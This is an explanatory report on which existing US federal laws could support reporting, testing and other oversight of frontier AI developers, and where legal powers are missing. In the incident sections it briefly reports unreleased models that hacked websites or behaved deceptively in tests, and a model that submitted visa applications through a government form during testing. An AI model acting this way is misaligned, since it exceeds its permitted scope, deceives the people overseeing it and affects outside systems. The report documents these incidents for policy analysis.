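# Which Existing US Federal Laws Could Be Used to Govern Frontier AI, and Which Powers Are Missing

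## What powers would a government need over frontier AI, and how is an existing law judged to supply one?

Frontier models are the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time, and the small number of companies that train them are called developers. The United States has no general federal licensing or safety statute for these models, so an administration that wants to restrain a developer or obtain its help has to look for the power in laws that Congress passed for other purposes, such as wartime production, export control, sanctions and consumer protection. The questions are which of those laws apply to a frontier developer, how far each one goes, and where no law exists.

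The answer changes with the task. Seven tasks, or governance functions, cover most of what a government might need to do.

- Reporting: a developer has to tell an agency what it is training, how much compute (chips and data-center capacity) it is using and what its own safety tests found.
- Compelled testing: officials or outside experts get access to a model before its release and run their own tests, whether or not the developer agrees.
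- Directing compute: the government moves its own work to the front of the queue at a cloud company or chipmaker, or decides who gets scarce chips.
- Restricting exports: a company needs a license before it sends chips or models abroad, or lets foreign customers use them remotely.
- Securing weights: an agency sets and inspects rules for guarding the model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who copies them and has enough compute can run the model.
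- Halting training or deployment: an official orders a developer to stop a training run or withdraw a model from its customers, perhaps within hours.
- Seizing control: the government takes over a company, its data centers or its models, and either runs them or gives orders to the managers who do.

### Where federal power comes from

The president and federal agencies have only the powers that the Constitution or an act of Congress gives them. Congress gives some powers directly to an agency and others to the president, who usually delegates them to agencies. For example, the Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA) gives the president the power to direct and fund industry for national defense.

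An executive order is the president's instruction to the executive branch. It can use a power granted by statute but cannot create one. For example, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to require developers of powerful models to report on their training runs, security and test results. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) traced that duty mainly to section 705 of the Defense Production Act (DPA), which lets the president collect information from companies. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the duty but left section 705 in the statute for a later president to use.

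Some statutes grant powers that the president can use only after declaring a national emergency. Of these, presidents most often invoke the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which lets them block or regulate transactions involving foreign interests. The president must first identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. In the Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), Chief Justice Roberts pointed out that Congress in practice needs a veto-proof majority to end such an emergency, and that dozens remain in effect, the oldest dating from the Iranian hostage crisis more than four decades ago.

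Some laws expire unless renewed, including the Defense Production Act (DPA), which has had a sunset clause since 1950, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 renewals and at least two lapses in the past forty years, the latest in October and November 2025. According to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*, the main consequence of a lapse is that agencies cannot issue new rated contracts, which suppliers must fill ahead of others, though existing ones continue. A few sections never expire, including those on voluntary agreements between companies and on the review of foreign investment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025).

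Most of the Act's powers were again due to expire on September 30, 2026, and a bill to extend them for five years was before Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*. On October 8, the Department of Energy promised up to $150 million under the Act (*Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery*, 2026), a sign that the administration regarded at least its funding power as still in force. Congress often extends expiring laws for a few weeks at a time, so anyone considering an order under such a law should first check its expiry date. For example, a stopgap extends the liability protections in the main cyber threat-sharing law only until December 11, 2026, according to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026).

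### The steel seizure

The Supreme Court considered what a president can do without a statute in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). With American troops fighting in Korea, the steelworkers' union called a national strike to start at 12:01 a.m. on April 9. A few hours before the deadline, President Truman ordered the secretary of commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Sawyer told the company presidents to stay on as operating managers for the United States. The companies obeyed under protest and sued. A district court ruled for them on April 30, and the Supreme Court did the same on June 2 by six votes to three.

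Justice Black wrote for the majority that the president's power "must stem either from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself." The government did not rely on an act of Congress. Two statutes allowed seizures, but the government admitted that it had not met their conditions, and it called the procedure in one of them, the DPA as it then stood, "much too cumbersome." (Congress let that part of the DPA expire in 1953.) Black also found that the president's role as commander in chief did not give him the power, because taking private property to keep factories open was a job for lawmakers, even in wartime.

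Chief Justice Vinson, dissenting, argued that Congress had approved enormous sums for defense programs that depended on steel, and that a president with a duty to carry out those programs could act to keep the steel coming. A president who took over an AI company in the name of national security, without a statute authorizing it, would be making much the same argument, which the majority rejected.

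Justice Jackson agreed with the result but thought Black's account too rigid, and it is Jackson's separate opinion that lawyers now treat as the working test. Presidential power, on this view, rises and falls with what Congress has done:

1. When Congress has authorized the act, expressly or by implication, the president's power is at its maximum. Courts presume that the act is valid, and the challenger carries a heavy burden.
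2. When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president works in a "zone of twilight" and can rely only on the independent powers of the office. Jackson expected events to decide such cases more than legal theory.
3. When the president acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress, the power is "at its lowest ebb," and a court can uphold the act only by finding that Congress had no say in the matter.

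Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category because Congress had set procedures for seizing or condemning industrial plants, and Truman had used none of them. Black added that Congress had rejected an amendment in 1947 that would have allowed emergency seizures in labor disputes. A developer's lawyers could similarly cite an AI bill that Congress voted down, though a bill that dies in committee is much weaker evidence of what Congress wanted.

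### How courts read an old statute

A vaguely worded statute may not be enough to support a very large power. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress for a power of vast economic or political significance. In *Learning Resources*, Chief Justice Roberts listed earlier cases in which the Supreme Court had refused readings that the statutes' words might have allowed. Permission to "waive or modify" student-aid rules did not cover cancelling $430 billion of debt. Authority to set the "best system of emission reduction" did not let the Environmental Protection Agency push the country away from coal, and a mandate for safe workplaces did not extend to a vaccine requirement for 84 million people. The justices considered the breadth of the claimed power, its economic and political significance, and whether anyone had used the statute that way before.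 The last factor is a difficulty for most orders to a frontier developer, because the statutes predate frontier models.

Courts have not settled how firmly the doctrine applies to national security. In the 2026 case, the Supreme Court ruled that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs, but only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined the part of Roberts's opinion that relied on the doctrine and refused to exempt emergency statutes from it. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson reached the same result through an ordinary reading of the text. Justice Kavanaugh's dissent, which Justices Thomas and Alito joined, would have exempted foreign affairs. Roberts rejected that exemption too, but mostly because the Constitution gives the tariff power to Congress alone, which is not true of everything a president might do about AI and foreign threats. Government lawyers defending an AI order as a security measure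 would therefore have some basis for arguing that the doctrine does not apply. Their argument would be weaker if the order mainly affected an American company's domestic business.

The Supreme Court also made it harder for agencies to defend their readings of statutes when it overruled *Chevron* (1984) in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Under *Chevron*, a court that found a statute silent or ambiguous had to accept the agency's reading if it was permissible, even if the judges would have read the statute differently. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may still give weight to an agency's view, particularly where it rests on technical facts the agency knows well, and earlier decisions that upheld agency actions under *Chevron* still stand.

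Under *Loper Bright*, an agency still has discretion if the best reading of a statute is that Congress granted it. The court then sets the limits of that discretion and checks that the agency made a reasoned decision within them. The exact wording of a statute therefore matters more than it did before the ruling. Section 705 of the DPA gives the president real but limited discretion to decide what information the government needs to administer the Act and how to collect it. But if the Commerce Department claimed that some other word in the Act covers a trained model, a judge could consider that reading and reject it.

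### Two inventories of existing law

In 2024, two groups catalogued how existing statutes could be used to govern AI. Bullock and colleagues, at the Institute for Law & AI, started by imagining a regime in which the government would track and license AI hardware and the creation of frontier models, and would license the models' dissemination. They then looked for any statute that might contribute to this regime and sorted these into eleven groups, from most to least relevant.

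| Group of authorities | Possible use for frontier AI | Likelihood of use, as Bullock and colleagues saw it in July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Collect information, prioritize contracts, subsidize industry | Already in use; further use reasonably likely |
| Export controls | License exports of chips, software and data | Already in use; further use likely |
| Emergency powers | Restrict foreign transactions (IEEPA); close or seize devices (Communications Act) | IEEPA in use; Communications Act unlikely |
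| Federal funding conditions | Attach safety terms to contracts and grants | Reasonably likely |
| Federal Trade Commission | Act against unfair or deceptive practices; study the industry | Unlikely for licensing; possible for tracking |
| Foreign investment review | Block or unwind foreign stakes in AI companies | Unlikely to be direct; could help |
| Atomic Energy Act | Control models able to produce nuclear weapons data | Somewhat unlikely without new legislation |
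| Copyright law | Interrupt training on copyrighted works | Unlikely to be direct |
| Antitrust law | Leave room for safety agreements between developers | Unlikely to be direct; could help |
| Biological and chemical weapons laws | Sue to stop the release of a model that aids weapons-making | Unlikely |
| Federal Select Agent Program | Extend safeguards on dangerous pathogens to biological models | Unlikely |

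The list is deliberately overinclusive, and some entries in its lower half are unlikely to work. Bullock and colleagues' short answer to whether existing law can support the whole regime is "no," because a full one would need legislation.

In their ratings, Bullock and colleagues estimate whether officials will use a law. They decline to give odds that the use would survive a lawsuit, because too much would depend on how an agency drafted the order. They judge laws by whether they could support tracking and licensing, so they mention compelled testing, weight security and a government takeover only in passing. Some details are also out of date, since the memo treats Executive Order 14110 as in force and gives September 2025 as the DPA's expiry date.

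The other inventory, *How Agencies Can Deploy Existing Statutory Authorities To Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, is organized by agency. Dobbs-Allsopp, Shaw and colleagues wrote it in June 2024 for the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, and Governing for Impact, a regulatory policy group. They took the idea from a 2020 White House request that agencies list their own powers over AI, which only the health department appears to have answered in detail. The inventory makes more than 80 recommendations for the White House, the Labor and Education Departments, and the housing and financial regulators.

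Most of these concern the use of AI in hiring, lending or housing, and few would apply to the training of a frontier model. *A Roadmap for Regulating High-Risk AI Under Existing US Law* (Klarman and Conner, 2024), a summary by leaders of the two groups, mentions some that come closer, including freezing the assets behind an AI technology that contributes to a national emergency, and placing Amazon, Microsoft and Google under Federal Reserve supervision because so much of the financial system runs on their clouds. But the inventory has no chapter on the Commerce Department, the Defense Department or the Federal Trade Commission, which administer several of the most promising laws in the table above. Dobbs-Allsopp and colleagues also did not analyze litigation risk. They expected the Supreme Court to weaken or overturn *Chevron*, and it overturned it in *Loper Bright* the same month. Klarman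 and Conner concede that the powers they found are not enough by themselves.

### Four grades

Neither inventory takes one function at a time and asks how good the legal support for it is. Four grades do that job.

- Clear: the text fits the function, and the government has used it this way. Licensing the export of advanced chips to China is an example.
- Plausible: the text fits, but the use is untested.
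- Strained: the function depends on a contested reading. Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president, in an emergency, close certain devices that emit electromagnetic radiation and could serve as navigational aids. To shut a data center with it, the government would have to persuade a court that servers are such devices.
- Absent: no statute supports the function on any reasonable reading.

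Each grade applies to one authority used for one function, so the same statute can be clear for one purpose and strained for another. Past use counts because judges treat a lack of it as a warning sign that the law may not grant the power.

Title I of the DPA lets the president give priority to contracts that promote the national defense. An order requiring a cloud company to fill a Defense Department contract from its existing computing capacity before it serves other customers would fit that language. Congress has authorized the act, so Jackson's first category applies, and moving one customer ahead of others is hardly a major question. Federal agencies used the same power to obtain masks and ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic. For cloud capacity, however, *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* cites only a suggestion that the government could do this in a crisis,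 so the grade is plausible, and close to clear. An order requiring a developer to put other work ahead of its next frontier model would rest on the same statute, but the grade would drop to strained because agencies used the power during the pandemic to speed up production, never to slow it.

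## Can the government require AI developers to report on their models?

The government can require developers to report most kinds of information about their models, although as of December 2026 no federal regulation written for frontier models requires regular reports. The power comes from section 705 of the Defense Production Act (DPA) and from the Federal Trade Commission Act, which lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, question companies about their business. The government has used both laws on frontier developers, but neither clearly supports a permanent duty to tell officials promptly when something goes wrong.

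### What section 705 allows

*The Defense Production Act of 1950* lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise," which covers both a general rule for a whole industry and a demand to one company. The president may require a company to file reports and keep records, inspect its files, premises and property, and take sworn testimony. The president may also use this power to study how well American industry can support the national defense. The power lasts for two years after the Act expires, so a short lapse should not interrupt it.

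Before sending a questionnaire, officials must define the scope and purpose of the inquiry and make sure that no federal "or other responsible agency" already has adequate data.

A person who willfully refuses to comply faces a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but the prison term matters to its managers. The government can also ask a federal district court to enforce a subpoena, and a company that defies the court's order is in contempt.

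A report on training methods or security weaknesses would be valuable to a developer's competitors and to thieves. If a company asks for confidential treatment, officials may not disclose what it submits unless the president determines that withholding it would be contrary to the interest of national defense. An official who willfully breaks this rule faces the same criminal penalties as a company that refuses to report. However, the section sets no security standard for the agency's own computers.

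The Commerce Department has mostly used section 705 for industrial-base assessments, surveys of the companies in an industry that matters to defense. According to *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, the department finished one on information and communications technology supply chains in February 2022. Its last assessment of the AI sector dates from 1994.

### The reporting rule under Executive Order 14110

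President Biden's order of October 2023 turned this survey power into a continuing duty. Section 4.2 applied to companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models," meaning general-purpose models that could pose serious risks to security. They had to give the Commerce Department information on:

- the training of the model, and the security measures protecting the training run;
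- who owned and held the model weights, and how the company guarded them;
- the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harmful things.

Companies with very large computing clusters had to report those too. (A separate part of the order, based on the emergency economic powers law, dealt with the foreign customers of cloud companies.)

Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order*, a law firm's note to clients, puts this at about 318 times the computation that went into GPT-3, the model OpenAI released in 2020. The threshold is easier to picture as a length of time. Take a data center with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second. Chips spend part of a training run waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 40% of their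 maximum speed:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations a second

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 29 days

The same data center could repeat GPT-3's training in a little over two hours.

This kind of threshold is useful because a company can calculate whether it will cross it before training begins, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. But the threshold is based on size rather than danger, and better training methods can produce the same abilities with less computation. Morrison Foerster also expected some companies to build models and clusters just below the threshold, as Nvidia had done with chips when the government restricted exports.

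The reporting duty took effect by the end of January 2024. Boak (2024) reported in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* that developers had committed to a set of categories for their safety tests but did not yet have to follow a common standard. Without one, officials would have had trouble comparing companies' results. The department published little about what it asked for.

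In September 2024 the department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. Developers would have reported large training runs under way or planned for the next six months, and then answered the department's questions about them. The proposal would have amended the department's existing regulations on industrial-base surveys, which suggests its lawyers wanted to present the duty as an extension of established practice. The department had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and no court decided whether section 705 supported the duty.

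### Was the reporting duty legal?

Republican officials, libertarian commentators and some industry lobbyists doubted that the DPA allowed the government to require these reports. One objection was that the DPA is about production, not restriction. This is a fair description of the Act's history but a weak reading of section 705, which concerns information and is separate from the Act's production powers. A company that files a report remains free to train its model. Another objection was that AI did not present a national emergency. Section 705 does not require one, and under the Act's statement of policy, agencies are to assess industry "under both peacetime and emergency conditions." Bullock and colleagues consider both objections legally dubious.

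Mehra (2025) makes the fullest case against the order in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University. Mehra concedes that section 705 is worded broadly but points out that the information must serve the enforcement or administration of the Act. Mehra reads the Act as meant to ensure that critical goods and services are available for national defense, but argues that the order sought abstract knowledge about a technology that was not in short supply and justified this with concerns such as bias, fraud and lost jobs.

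The Act's definitions are too broad to support this view. "National defense" includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, which may be "physical or cyber-based." The president may also designate any technology as critical if it is essential to the national defense. Shortages matter for the Act's subsidies, but section 705 does not mention them. Most of the language Mehra quotes about social harms comes from the order's opening statements of purpose and principle, while section 4.2 itself referred to national defense and critical infrastructure.

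Still, Mehra is right that the link to the Act has to be real. Asking whether a model can help attackers shut down a power grid is clearly connected to protecting critical infrastructure, but asking whether it discriminates between job applicants is not. If a future president put both questions in the same questionnaire, it would be easy to challenge.

Mehra also suggests that the major questions doctrine could apply, citing the likely cost of compliance and the 694 AI bills that state legislators introduced in 2024. But the brief gives no estimate of the cost, and requiring a few very large companies to file reports looks minor compared with the student-debt plan that the Supreme Court rejected. The Commerce Department has also demanded information under this section many times. Mehra accepts that courts would probably defer to an order that made AI companies disclose security vulnerabilities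 to guard against foreign adversaries, if it addressed specific threats and tangible defense needs. Much of what a government would want to know about frontier models could fit within those limits.

The objection with the most support in the text is that the order required reports on an "ongoing basis," with no end date, whereas past surveys covered an industry at a single point in time. Bullock and colleagues, who otherwise defend the order's legality, call this unusual. They also note that when Congress renewed the Act in 1992, President George H. W. Bush said that using section 705 to collect industrial data in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of people in business. His remark has no legal force, but it shows that a president who held the power thought it had limits.

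The wording of section 705 leaves it unclear whether the government can impose a permanent reporting rule. The president may act by regulation and may require companies to keep records, and both normally involve a continuing obligation. But the conditions on the power refer to an "investigation, inspection, or inquiry" whose scope officials have defined beforehand, which suggests a survey with an end. The Commerce Department could reduce the legal risk by sending developers a new questionnaire every quarter or every year, each with its own stated scope and purpose. That would produce nearly the same information as a permanent rule but require more paperwork.

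### What the Federal Trade Commission can find out

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the FTC order companies to answer questions for a study of their industry, without a national defense purpose or any suspicion of wrongdoing. The statute allows for annual as well as special reports. In January 2024 the FTC sent such orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about investments and partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies. In September 2025 it sent orders to seven chatbot makers, including OpenAI, Google and xAI. According to Bloomberg Law's *Meta, OpenAI Face FTC Inquiry on Chatbot Impact on Kids* (2025), the FTC asked how they measure, test and monitor their products and what they do to limit use by children and teenagers.

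With a few changes, those questions could cover hacking or weapons-related abilities instead of effects on children. But Section 6(b) studies can take years to produce a report (Claims Journal, 2025). In the meantime, the agency can use what it learns to open an investigation.

When the FTC investigates a possible violation, it can use a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena that compels documents, written answers or testimony before any lawsuit. It sent demands to Anthropic and OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests. Each demand ran to more than 50 pages and asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials, and privacy policies, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). The agency had begun the investigation that summer, according to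 CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

On October 26 the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that, according to an agency spokesperson, individuals at other AI companies had received such demands too. The spokesperson did not name them. Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public, warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

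The request for marketing materials makes sense because section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it involves a statement or omission that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning it could affect their decisions. Suppose a developer tells customers that it tests every model for hacking ability before release, then skips the tests to meet a launch date. The statement is false, and a business that gives the model access to its computers could easily show that it relied on the statement. The case would be harder if the statement appeared only in a long technical document that few customers read.

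There is some precedent for such a case. In August 2023 the FTC sued Automators over exaggerated claims about its AI tools, though that company did not train frontier models. A group of state attorneys general is already testing a similar theory against a frontier developer, OpenAI. According to Curi, they sued it under consumer protection laws on the day the FTC sent its first demands, alleging that it misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

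However, section 5 mainly gives developers a reason to be truthful in what they choose to say. It does not generally require them to describe their safety practices, and a cautious company could respond by promising less. The ban on unfair practices applies whatever a company has promised, but the FTC must show a substantial injury to consumers that they could not reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. If a model breaks into another company's servers during a test, the developer's customers may suffer no injury. Bullock and colleagues note that commentators have called section 5 an "awkward tool" for national security risks such as weapons development.

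A successful case could still lead to regular outside checks on one company. Most of the FTC's lawsuits over poor data security ended in settlements under which the company adopted better practices and accepted third-party audits. A similar settlement with a frontier developer could require it to report on its safeguards for years, but would not bind its competitors.

### Incident reports

Investigators can ask about an incident only once they know or suspect it happened. In October 2026, Anthropic told the State Department that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications during testing through a public form on the department's website, one in May and 19 in August. None went through, and the model did not compromise any agency system, but the government learned of the first application about five months after it was sent.

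The White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded that every AI company must notify the government of such incidents and fix the problem, calling this a national security obligation and not a voluntary step. The statement did not specify any penalty or means of enforcement, according to Aydogan (2026), *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*.

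Neither a task force nor an executive order can create a legal duty by announcing one. Companies may well comply anyway, since FTC chair Andrew Ferguson also co-chairs the task force. The task force later also tried to encourage reporting by urging agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*.

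The Commerce Department could try to supply the missing legal basis by issuing a regulation under section 705 that requires developers to report incidents within, say, 72 hours. The words "reports" and "by regulation" in that section would support its case. But an open-ended duty to report future incidents is hard to describe as an inquiry with a defined scope, and a developer would argue that the regulation's real purpose was to regulate safety rather than to administer the DPA. Congress could settle the matter by passing a law such as the proposed AI Incident Reporting Act.

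Three states have passed their own reporting laws without waiting for Congress. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A similar Illinois law also takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires annual independent audits from 2028. These laws could help the FTC, because a published safety framework is a public statement that the agency can check against the developer's conduct. They could also complicate a federal demand under section 705, since a developer might argue that a state agency already has the data.

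### How strong is the authority?

Section 705 clearly authorizes a survey of frontier developers with a defined scope, and the Commerce Department has used it for such surveys in other industries. It plausibly authorizes regular reports on training runs, compute and test results. The department required such reports for about a year, but no court has reviewed the practice. The FTC has clear authority to demand documents and testimony about suspected deception, and a section 5 case over a frontier developer's false safety claims is plausible. Using section 705 to create a standing federal duty to report incidents promptly would be strained, and the FTC's powers are a poor substitute because the agency has to know what to ask. The overall grade for reporting is plausible.

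## Can any federal agency compel testing before a model is released?

No federal agency has clear authority to test a frontier model before its developer releases it, and no statute requires developers in general to wait for government approval. Officials test unreleased models, but only because developers have agreed to it. In June 2026 the government asked OpenAI to limit the launch of a finished model. OpenAI complied, which started an argument over whether the process was still voluntary.

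"Mandatory testing" can mean several things. Suppose a developer has finished a model and officials worry that it could help someone attack the power grid. They could tell the developer to:

- hand over the results of tests it has already run;
- run a further test that they specify;
- let government experts test the model themselves;
- keep the model off the market until they approve it.

The legal support gets weaker as the list goes on.

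### Results and further tests

Test results are information, so officials can demand them under section 705 of the Defense Production Act (DPA), as the Commerce Department did under President Biden's order. But a developer that never tested its model on power grids can truthfully say it has no results.

To fill that gap, officials would have to order a specified new test, and the case for doing so under section 705 is strained. They could argue that the section lets them require reports, and that a company sometimes has to do some work to write one. But a serious test of hacking ability can occupy specialists for weeks, and it produces knowledge that nobody had before. When Congress wants an agency to be able to order tests, it usually says so. The Toxic Substances Control Act, for example, lets the Environmental Protection Agency order a manufacturer to test a chemical. Section 705 has no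 such language.

### Can officials demand access to the model?

In spring 2026 the Trump administration was considering a review system that would give the government "first access" to new models. In *Kicking the Tires* (2026), Dean Ball of the Mercatus Center and Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI law at the University of Texas, argued that the president probably could not make developers take part. They quickly dismissed two of the three statutes they considered, the emergency economic powers law and the Communications Act, because courts would be unlikely to accept such stretched readings of them.

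They took the Defense Production Act more seriously and reviewed it title by title. Title I lets the government give defense contracts priority, and Title III lets it subsidize production. Title VII, which contains section 705, is a "potpourri" of provisions that mostly help the government administer the rest of the Act. They argued that section 705's power to gather information is meant for finding weak points in supply chains, and that handing a model to the government "does not fit neatly" into any part of the Act. They called their review preliminary because the administration had not said which law it would rely on.

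The best reply is that section 705 lets the president inspect a company's "premises or property," and a trained model is among the most valuable property a frontier developer owns. Ball and Frazier do not discuss the word "property" in detail. The obvious way to inspect a model is to run it. A two-week inspection of a model's hacking ability, on the developer's own computers, would have a defined scope and a real connection to defense.

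This reading is defensible, but a court could easily reject it. Testing a model is more like operating a factory's machines for two weeks than looking at them. Testers also learn most from a version of the model without its safeguards, which the developer may have to prepare, and a power to inspect property hardly includes a power to make the owner modify it. No agency has used section 705 this way, and after *Loper Bright* judges would not have to defer to the Commerce Department's reading. Using section 705 to compel testing is therefore a stretch, though somewhat less of one than Ball and Frazier suggest. Even if a court allowed it, section 705 would not stop the developer from releasing the model before testing was finished.

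The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has another possible route, though it is also strained. In an investigation, the FTC can demand documents, including electronic files and other stored data, and its lawyers could argue that model weights are stored data. But the FTC must first suspect a violation, so it could not use this power to test every new model.

### Why drug and aircraft regulators can require approval

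The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act prohibits anyone from introducing a new drug into interstate commerce without current approval from the Food and Drug Administration. Under aviation law, the Federal Aviation Administration certifies an aircraft design after finding that it meets safety standards. The agency can run the tests it considers necessary or make the applicant run them. Nobody may fly a civil aircraft commercially without an airworthiness certificate. Both laws ban unapproved products, set a standard for approval and provide penalties.

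Congress gave drug regulators the power to require testing before release by passing new laws. Under the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906, regulators could act against a drug only once it was on sale, and only if it was impure or mislabeled. In 1937, a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. Officials could seize it because its maker had called it an "elixir," which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring manufacturers to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. In 1962, after thalidomide caused severe birth defects abroad, Congress also required proof that a new drug worked and explicit approval from regulators.

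Congress has not given any agency general authority to require that AI models be approved before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and standards and does not license products. In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress asked NIST for a "voluntary" framework for AI risk. The commerce secretary has since made CAISI the industry's main point of contact in government for testing, but that did not give it the power to compel testing.

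### What CAISI gets by agreement

CAISI can still learn a great deal from developers that cooperate. On May 5, 2026, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover testing before and after release. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings, while an inspector relying on section 705 might get neither.

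OpenAI and Anthropic had signed earlier agreements with NIST. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the agreements did not make the tests transparent to the public or cover every frontier developer.

Ball and Frazier proposed building on this arrangement. CAISI would test a model two or three weeks before its general release and share any warning with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. If a serious incident looked imminent, that agency could use an existing federal fund to help hospitals, local governments and others strengthen their defenses. Developers would have a reason to agree, because a company that skipped the tests would be blamed for any attacks that followed. The plan needs no new law, but it depends on every important developer taking part.

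### Executive Order 14409

President Trump also chose a voluntary system, but gave the intelligence agencies a larger role. On June 2, 2026, he signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which cites the Constitution and laws in general as its basis, but no particular statute. Section 3 gave a group of agencies 60 days to do two things.

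One was to set up a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model." After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence, decides which models qualify. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, noted that this leaves the decision to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST.

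The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can use it to ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to the model for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" that will get the model early.

Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer gives the model to the other trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a review before public release. If a company planned to give a model to a few banks and utilities on September 1 and to the public on October 1, the government's access could begin on August 2.

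Breaking Defense (2026), a trade publication, argued that developers could decline to share their models but could not opt out of the NSA's oversight. This is true of models already on sale, which the NSA can measure without the developer's cooperation. But the NSA needs the developer's help to measure an unreleased model, and designation under the order carries no duty or penalty.

Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. Agencies therefore cannot use section 3 as the source of such a power, but they keep the powers they have under other laws, which a later section of the order expressly preserves. A White House official later went further than the text by describing the disclaimer as a bar on mandatory licensing. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used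 export controls to cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's most capable models, which led the company to withdraw them from all its customers.

### The framework nobody outside can read

On August 3 the White House said the framework was complete but that it would not publish it. The order classifies the capability threshold but not the framework itself. An official said the government did not have to share the framework with everyone just because it was unclassified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Only companies that might take part would get the details, according to Forlini's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

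Officials went through the document the next day with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to it. The companies could not scan or photograph it, so they have been working largely from memory, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). One person familiar with the process said the government's definition of a covered model amounts to telling companies that they know when they are making one.

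*Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (Axios, 2026) describes some of the framework's contents, based on accounts from people briefed on the meetings. The framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither criterion clearly. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from several parts of the administration take part, and they encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release.

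The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. This is a significant gap because testing before release matters more for an open model than for a closed one of the same ability. If someone finds a problem after release, the developer can withdraw or repair a closed model but cannot recall weights that thousands of people have copied. However, the most capable American models are closed, so the framework does cover the ones that worry officials most.

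The document was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It remained unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

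The government's first big intervention in a launch since the order happened before the framework was ready. OpenAI had planned to release its GPT-5.6 models widely on June 26, but the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked it to stagger the release, according to the Miami Herald. Neither office has the power to license software.

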